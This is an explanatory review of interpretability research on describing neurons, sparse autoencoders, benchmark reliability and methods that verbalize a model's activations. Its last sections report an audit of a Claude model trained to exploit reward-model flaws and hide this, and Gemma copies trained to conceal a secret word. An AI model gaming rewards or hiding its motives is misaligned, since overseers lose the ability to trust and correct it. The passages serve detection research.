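OpenAI warned that some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly. Its researchers raised the descriptions' scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, measuring each neuron's activations on them, and letting GPT-4 revise its description. GPT-4 had new evidence as well as another attempt, so the higher scores don't show that the first descriptions were too short.

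Many of the descriptions were too broad. A describer that sees only pizza excerpts that strongly activate a neuron has no evidence about whether the neuron also responds to pasta. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) addresses this by using sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. It also divides each description into components and refines it over several rounds, which improved the descriptions. The paper studied autoencoder features, and nobody knows how much its methods would help with GPT-2 XL's neurons.

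### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes as an efficient way to store many concepts in few neurons.

Suppose a model has to represent three subjects with two neurons. Football gives the neurons activations of 1 and 0, tax gives 0 and 1, and cooking gives 0.7 and 0.7. The first neuron is active for football and cooking, and the second for tax and cooking, so neither has a simple description. But the two activations add up to 1.4 for cooking and 1 for football or tax. A new unit that is active only when the sum exceeds 1.2 responds to cooking alone, as long as football and tax don't appear together. Any two given subjects rarely appear in the same text, so the overlap rarely causes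 errors.

Bills and colleagues tested this idea by looking for better combinations of neurons in layer 10. They started from a random combination, called a direction, and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activity. Holding the simulation fixed, they adjusted the direction to raise its correlation with the simulated values, then asked for a new description and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged a score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons.

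GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and ran the simulations for both, so it could do the task when the unit was suitable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was simply too weak. But the procedure optimised the same score it reported, so it favoured directions that are easy to describe. These directions might account for very little of what the layer does.

Two of OpenAI's other experiments also suggest that low scores are at least partly due to the neurons. Scores improved when the team trained models with different activation functions, which determine when a neuron becomes active. Scores fell sharply when the team applied the same explanation method to larger models.

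Sparse autoencoders search for useful combinations of neurons without using a describer. In 2023, Anthropic researchers argued in the company's online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that the typical feature they found was interpretable and that the features explained a non-trivial part of the layer they studied. This partly addresses the worry about OpenAI's directions, because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole layer's activity.

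If the descriptions worked because the unit changed, neurons scored low because they were the wrong units to describe. There may be no short description of what makes a given neuron active, even if the layer's activity can be described fairly briefly in terms of other units. The evidence is not conclusive, since features from autoencoders trained on randomised models can score almost as well.

Learned features can also be polysemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features that contribute most to the total activation are less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates of one another. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of features supplied 7.8 percent of the activation on a typical input, and in some autoencoders they supplied over 30 percent. A score that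 weights all features equally therefore makes an autoencoder look easier to understand than it is.

### Errors in the high-scoring descriptions

The roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8 looked like clear successes. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of them. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active when those words or phrases appeared in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the description.

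On average, a neuron was active on 64 percent of the examples that fitted its description, and only 50 percent of the examples that activated it fitted the description. The neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another. The average F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56. It was 0 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, so the original descriptions did much better than random pairing.

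The original score misses many of these errors because it uses so few excerpts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000," with the description "year 2000 and 2001." The description is wrong about every "2001," but the score can fall only if "2001" appears in the test. If a fraction *n* of excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

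1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about 5n when n is small

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001," the chance is about 0.5 percent. In the other 99.5 percent of cases, the description can get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is false.

Huang and colleagues' test is harsh in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero. The description "years" would do badly for a neuron that is strongly active on years and faintly active on many other words, although the faint activity would hardly affect a correlation. OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 means the description covers most of a neuron's strongest activity. But anyone who took such a description to mean "active on years and nothing else" would often be wrong.

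Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect GPT-2 XL's output as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron carries the year that the model uses here, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests on unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and capital cities, replacing the activations of 1 to 100 percent of the neurons in a layer.

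They chose the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, at random, and by a simple procedure that picks neurons with high activations on the relevant words and low activations on other words. The descriptions did about as well as random choice on most tasks. They did better only for numbers, where they were still far behind the simple procedure. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that the procedure ranked highest accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The procedure had an advantage because it used activations from the test inputs. Even so, it would have been a better way to find the neurons that matter for a concept than GPT-4's descriptions.

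The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the output as predicted. They also trained a linear classifier to detect each concept from several neurons at once. Its F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions were similar and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from one layer. Random neurons did almost as well, so the information is spread widely, which again suggests that single neurons are the wrong unit.

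The gap between describing activity and predicting effects remains with learned features. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. They compared how well descriptions predicted the features' activity with how well strengthening those features steered the model's output. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in about 65 percent of pairs of autoencoders, the one with the better descriptions was also better for steering. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the relationship disappeared.

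### What newer models achieve

Much of the later work replaces simulation with easier tests. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a test called detection, in which a language model reads a description of a feature and predicts which whole texts activate it. In another test, fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the language model classifies the marked tokens as fitting the description or not.

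Two newer language models, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, appear to do well at fuzzing. On 500 autoencoder features from a small version of GPT-2, their average balanced accuracy was 0.838, where guessing gives 0.5. But Chen found that the answer can usually be predicted from the number of marks alone. Texts that activate the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that ignores the description and only counts marks scored 0.969. That rule relied on being given the number of marks in the inactive texts, but a version without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

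Chen then rebuilt the test so that the marks no longer differed between the two kinds of text. The counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while Llama-3.1-70B's changed by 0.001. Llama had apparently not relied on the number of marks, though its original score could not have shown that.

Newer describers have brought modest gains. Chen compared descriptions of 49 features by GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, using Jev as the simulator. On excerpts cut so that a token's position gave no clue to its activation, GPT-4o mini's descriptions scored 0.062 higher on average and scored higher on 30 of the 49 features, which could be chance.

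These models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and Chen did not test any current closed language model as a simulator. A leading model might describe and simulate GPT-2 XL's neurons much better than GPT-4 did. If its scores also averaged about 0.2, a weak explainer would be a much less likely cause of the original failure.

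## Sparse autoencoders against random features

Features from a sparse autoencoder are usually easier to describe than single neurons. This may be because the autoencoder has found the units the language model uses, or because any large enough set of directions in the model's activations might include many that are easy to describe. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can give an autoencoder random features, score it in the usual way, and see how much worse it does than one with learned features.

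### The equations and the training objective

Let x be the list of n numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one token. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list z, with one entry for each of its m features, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. The function f sets most entries of z to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the rebuilt list when it is active. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

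‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

This objective penalizes reconstruction error and activity, and is much the same as the one Girrbach and Akata derived from a topic model.

Suppose λ is 2 and x is 5 times a single feature's direction, which has length 1. The loss is (5 − z)² + 2z, which is lowest at z = 4. The penalty on activity has reduced the feature's strength from 5 to 4, and it would set any strength below 1 to zero. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by limiting activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

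Researchers hope that x is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a large set, and that the columns of W_dec will match those directions. However, the objective only rewards reconstructing x accurately from sparse activations. It has no term for matching the model's own directions, because nobody knows what they are.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three restricted versions:

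- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions start at random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights fix which inputs excite each feature. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

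The experiments used two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many features as its layer had activation values, or 73,728 for Gemma, and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

Korznikov and colleagues then ran four standard tests. Explained variance is the R² of the rebuilt numbers. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features and used each description to predict which of 100 new excerpts activated the feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession, from other examples, then measures how accurately that feature classifies new ones. Causal editing copies selected feature values from one word to another. After values are copied from "Tokyo" to "Paris," the model should place Paris in Japan but still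 give French as its language. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the others.

The frozen features scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. The table lists the other scores for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 features active per token.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
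|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use the best frozen version for each test. No single frozen version matches full training on every test. Across both models and all frozen versions, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The probing gaps are still small, with random directions getting 87 percent of the way from guessing (0.5) to the fully trained score.

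The editing scores are harder to interpret because their floor is not zero. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, since it fails to change the intended fact but preserves the others. One frozen autoencoder on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for full training. On Llama, the test therefore barely distinguishes a working autoencoder from a broken one. On layer 12 of Gemma, if the floor is about 0.5, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only about a quarter of the way from the floor to full training's 0.72. Only the soft-frozen decoder matches full training there.

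That version can still learn a good deal. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction. If it turns 37 degrees towards the concept, its cosine similarity with the concept rises from about 0 to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any feature could reach an arbitrary concept's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a similarity of 0.6 is still far higher than a random direction would have.

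They also tried a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a new direction. Probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance did not depend on how far the directions could turn. The encoder could still learn, though. Freezing it is a harsher test of interpretability and probing, because both depend on when a feature is active. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

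### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody can check whether an autoencoder has found the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues ran a positive control on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active in each data point.

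In the easier setting, all 3,200 features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which organises its features in nested groups) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature.

In the more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about 6 percent of data points and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

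A few features can account for much of the data because some are much more common than others. With these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features supply about 59 percent of all activity. An autoencoder that finds them can rebuild much of the data and get part of the rest by combining learned features that don't match any true one. Explained variance also didn't distinguish TopK from the other designs here, though TopK had recovered about five times as many features.

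TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features. The other three designs rebuilt the data reasonably well without finding them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on active features, which leaves fewer other ways to rebuild the data. Someone who tried only the other three designs could easily have concluded that the features were unrecoverable.

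TopK may have benefited from being given the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when k rose from 20 to 50. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions remained competitive with fully trained ones.

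### What the null control can show

Freezing an autoencoder is close to a null control, because it removes much of what the autoencoder could have learned about the model. Training an ordinary autoencoder on a randomised language model is a different test, because it removes what the language model has learned. If frozen features score nearly as well as trained ones, a high score is not enough to show that the method found the model's own features.

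The result also doesn't prove that the trained features are meaningless. Suppose students who took a course average 90 on its exam, and students who never attended average 87. Those scores are poor evidence that the course taught anything, but the students who took it may have learned a lot that was not on the exam. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of autoencoders. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should also train the frozen versions and report the gap on each test.

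Random features can score well because a language model gives similar internal numbers to similar texts. The texts that lie furthest along a random direction therefore often have something in common. With more than 70,000 directions to choose from, some will line up fairly well with almost any concept. The meaning is already in the model's numbers, so a feature can score well without the autoencoder having discovered it.

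A successful edit can change a model's answer by a route that the model does not ordinarily use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers edited a direction with two parts. One part carried the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the answer by connecting them. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a successful edit as evidence about the edit, and ask for further tests before anyone claims that the unedited model works the same way.

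### Clustering the same activations

K-means, one of the oldest clustering methods, is another alternative that takes little compute, like random directions. It sorts the lists of internal numbers into groups and replaces each list with its group's average. This amounts to an autoencoder with exactly one active feature per token, always at the same strength.

In an informal comparison on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, k-means explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance when it used as many clusters as the autoencoders had features. Basic autoencoders explained about as much, and better ones often explained over 90 percent. Many clusters also seemed to have a single meaning, although nobody scored them systematically. High explained variance therefore does not show that a model's internal numbers are sums of many separate features, because k-means assigns each token to only one cluster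 and still explains most of the variance.

*SplInterp* (2025) proves that autoencoders generalise k-means and checks the relationship on 100 points in three clusters. The autoencoder's error was smaller than that of k-means but larger than that of k-means with an extra line fitted through each cluster. Larger models may be harder to cluster because one token can belong to several themes at once, so the result for Pythia may not hold for them.

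### Google DeepMind's negative results

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether autoencoders beat random features on the usual tests. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared autoencoders with simple methods on a task that matters in its own right, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. The team trained it on about 4,000 prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2, then tested it on prompts from other collections. Some of these contained new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards. The team expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns.

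Instead, the linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single feature did worse, even after the team trained the autoencoders further on chat data. Probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Some information was missing before the team selected any features. Probes trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt numbers had an AUC about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the originals.

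The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the data. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one didn't. The team fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair to autoencoders, although the team thinks simpler methods could have found the same flaw.

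Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test whether autoencoders break a model down into the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested the broader idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that its result was evidence against interpretability methods in general more than against autoencoders.

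A member of the team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggested the autoencoder lacked the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the autoencoder missed it. The team also lost confidence because several other applications had failed and the features had known defects. Marks's point is a good reason not to infer from this one experiment that the features are wrong. The reply is harder to dismiss on practical grounds, because the linear probe shows that the information was available and easy to use.

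The two sides ended up fairly close. In another reply, the team grouped autoencoders with general techniques such as clustering, rather than treating them as a way to find the model's true directions. Marks was happy to call them "fancy clustering" with some link to the model's workings, and said he had always used them that way. He still sees a use for them when the available data cannot isolate an unwanted concept. In his example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies relies partly on gender, and researchers can remove the gender features without examples labelled by gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

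### AxBench and the reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders and other methods on 500 concepts in each of four layers, two from each of two Gemma models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically generated descriptions of autoencoder features. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and each method had to tell the two kinds of text apart. In a second task, steering, each method had to make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

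The simplest method that used internal numbers was difference in means:

direction = (average internal numbers for texts with the concept) − (average for texts without it)

To score steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. In a later experiment, researchers strengthened an "alcohol" feature in Gemma and asked it for the French for "good evening." Gemma answered correctly, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the others, for an overall score of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½), or 1.5.

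| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen from labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the failure at detection came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to pick a feature for each concept, instead of relying on Neuronpedia's descriptions, the same autoencoder's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90 percent of the gap to difference in means. But word counts did about as well, and choosing features this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions partly explain the autoencoders' results.

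Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this in *Steering LLMs?* by describing the features differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball." They matched each feature to the tag that best fitted the posts on which it was active, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, though this made only a modest difference.

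On the larger Gemma model, features from several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, and scored far above the 0.14 to 0.19 that Wu and colleagues found for autoencoders on that model. Prompting was still better. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

The subtitle's claim that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines" is true of some baselines, but the comparison with LoRA doesn't fully support it. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts were simpler, and prompting scored higher on them than it had in AxBench, so LoRA might have too. They also kept only the concepts that best matched a feature, whereas AxBench sampled from the concepts listed on Neuronpedia. Their results do show that Wu and colleagues underestimated what a well-chosen feature can do.

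The simple method still did better in a newer comparison in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey. When researchers tried to control which language a model writes in, difference in means scored 84.5 on the model's original activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. The two scores came from different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

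Many of these disputes depend on differences of a few hundredths. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing autoencoders. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart the scores of two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

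For probing with a single feature, the minimum was 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller gap of 0.03 between random and trained directions, and it was not statistically significant in their own data either. For interpretability, the minimum was 0.016, so their gap of 0.03 on that measure is probably real if the minimum also applies to their version of the test.

Two of the tests can be misleading as well as noisy. Both delete the features most closely tied to a concept. One then measures whether the deletion removes a planted bias from a classifier. The other measures whether it damages the classifier for that concept more than the classifiers for related concepts. When the tests deleted 500 features, autoencoders scored lower the longer they had trained. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders also tended to score lower on the bias test when it deleted many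 features. Chanin advises against using either test.

The remaining tests could usually separate very different autoencoders but were less reliable on similar ones. Chanin trained four close variants three times each. On several tests, including single-feature probing, a different variant scored best in each round. The most reliable test was a newer form of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Anyone comparing a trained autoencoder with a frozen one would do best to start with that test and use several seeds.

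### Looking for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of the negative results come from tasks that do not suit autoencoders. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance. A probe can then look for it directly in the model's activations, which contain at least as much information as the autoencoder's features and usually more. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) fits this pattern. It compared probes on activations with probes on autoencoder features in four settings (scarce data, rare classes, wrong labels and shifted test data), and the autoencoder had no overall advantage in any of them.

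In discovery, the goal is to find the relevant concept. A researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks cannot train a probe for "surprise" before suspecting that surprise matters. An autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks. Peng and colleagues call such a concept unknown even if it is familiar, because the researcher did not know it was relevant.

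The distinction explains most of the results so far, including the question marks that Google DeepMind's team found in its own data. It also makes the results from frozen autoencoders less damaging. If a feature suggests that surprise attracts clicks, researchers can test this on new headlines, whether or not the language model uses that feature. However, the finding would do little to explain how the model works.

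Two of the paper's lead authors also created HypotheSAEs, the paper's main example of success. Their argument does not show that autoencoders are better at discovery than methods that need less compute. Clustering had already come fairly close to autoencoder features on restaurant reviews and job advertisements. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team also thought it was unclear whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internal numbers. Korznikov and colleagues did not test their frozen autoencoders on discovery. Running HypotheSAEs with random directions, and then with a random encoder, would show how much of its success depends on what the autoencoder learned.

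## Descriptions of a model's internal state against reading its input

A sparse autoencoder turns a model's activations into features, but someone still has to describe each feature. Some newer methods skip that step by inserting the activations of one language model (the target) into a second (the describing model), which answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. The describing model is often a copy of the target.

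*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that people can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Suppose a target model reads "Maria lives in Lyon," and a second model, asked to describe the target's internal state, answers that the text is about France. Anyone who had read the sentence could have given that answer. If the second model correctly answered that the target had treated Maria as a character in a novel, that might be privileged, since nothing in the sentence suggests it.

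People who study a model's activations nearly always have the input as well, so a simple baseline is to give the describing model the input text and the question without the activations.

### How the activations get in

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, copy the activations that one of the target's layers computes for the last token. The user gives the describing model a prompt that contains a placeholder, and the program replaces that model's activations at the placeholder with the copied ones. The describing model then continues the text as usual. If the describing model is a copy of the target, neither method needs training.

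The developers of Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first train the describing model on questions and answers about activations. They then insert into it the activations from one layer for all the input's tokens.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use a broader mixture of about a million training examples. Some ask about the target's instructions, some ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask for the words just before or after the activations. Their program adds the target's numbers to the placeholder's instead of overwriting them:

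new numbers = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the list at the placeholder, v is the list from the target, and ‖ ‖ means length. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a similar strength.

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question about it. In the version developed at Anthropic and presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the describing model writes a short text about one activation, and another model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*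 (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text."

### The same questions without the activations

In a study first posted in 2025, Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT on six sets of factual questions from earlier work on these methods. In a typical item, the text mentions the United States and the question is about its currency. The researchers used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and in each case built the describing model from the same model as the target. For the baseline, they gave that model the text and the question, with no extra training.

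An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. Patchscopes had an advantage because it got one attempt for each layer of the describing model, and only one had to be correct.

| Task | Questions | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
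| Food and country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Product's company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average of tasks | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

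The baseline beat Patchscopes on every task. On average it tied with LIT on Llama and beat it on Ministral.

The tie on Llama depends on giving all six tasks equal weight. If every question counts equally, LIT gets about 71 percent right and the baseline 66 percent, because LIT did better on the two large sets about athletes. On Ministral, the baseline still leads by 69 to 66 percent. LIT's lead on Llama may have little to do with activations, since LIT was trained to answer briefly and an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

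Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the input for a describing model to answer questions from the text alone. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstructions used activations for all the tokens, this copy scored between 0.42 and 0.82 on the six tasks, almost exactly as it had with the original text. LIT could therefore have got its results by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge, though the experiment doesn't show that it did.

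### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each one a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They trained the target model, but not the describing model, on biographies and interviews of these people. They then gave the target a text about one of the people and asked the describing model for that person's attributes.

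In the first version, the attributes matched the names, so a person with a Portuguese name might come from Brazil. LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time, twice as often as the text-only baseline. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3 percent. Most of its correct answers in the first version therefore probably came from guessing the country from the name. In the third version, the researchers made up all the names and attributes, and Patchscopes, LIT and the baseline scored zero on all six attributes.

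After the researchers trained the describing model on the made-up facts too, LIT averaged 0.24 over the six attributes and Patchscopes averaged 0.35. These scores could mean either that the describing model needed the vocabulary before it could read the activations, or that it was recalling the facts from training.

A further test helps to decide between these explanations. Only the describing model had learned the made-up facts, and the target was an ordinary Llama that had never encountered them. A method that reported only the target's knowledge should have done no better than guessing, but LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, slightly more than when both models had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of these scores, especially for Patchscopes with its many attempts, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference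 to them.

### What a tie leaves open

When a baseline that reads only the input scores as well as a method that is given the target's internal numbers, the test did not require those numbers. The method may still be able to use them. Suppose two people take a geography quiz and one has an atlas. If both have memorised every capital in the quiz, we can't tell from their equal scores whether the atlas is any good.

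The made-up people are a better test because the text doesn't contain the answers. However, a score of zero could mean either that the describing model missed the information or that the activations barely contained it. In Li and colleagues' later experiment, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations got only 18 to 38 percent of the attributes right. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test for their activation oracles, the target models correctly answered over 80 percent of open questions about the made-up people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The targets may have learned the facts too shallowly for any method to read them reliably.

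Activation oracles did find some of this information. With shuffled attributes, they named the right attribute about 14 percent of the time on three open models, compared with about 5 percent for describing models without the training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on the original models, so the oracles could not have memorised the invented people.

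They also tested copies of Gemma that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracles found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internal numbers. The input did not contain the word, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. Prompting the target sometimes helped. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three kinds of secret.

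Oracles can also appear to succeed by drawing on their own knowledge. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) used an oracle to look for facts that the Chinese model Qwen withholds. The oracle was a retrained Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and it answered more readily when they inserted no activations. Training it as an oracle may have made it less likely to withhold answers. Without the run that left out the activations, its answers could have been mistaken for a successful reading of Qwen's internal state.

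### Audits and rebuilt activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their main tests of natural language autoencoders. They use those tests to track progress during training, not to show that the method is uniquely useful. Their stronger evidence comes from an audit of a Claude model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data. Agents with earlier tools had not reliably done so.

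The describing model in that audit started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it inherited what the target had learned from documents about reward models' flaws. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a copy may answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activations. An auditor may not mind, because that knowledge came from the model under investigation. But the audit is then weaker evidence that the descriptions show what the target was computing at a particular moment.

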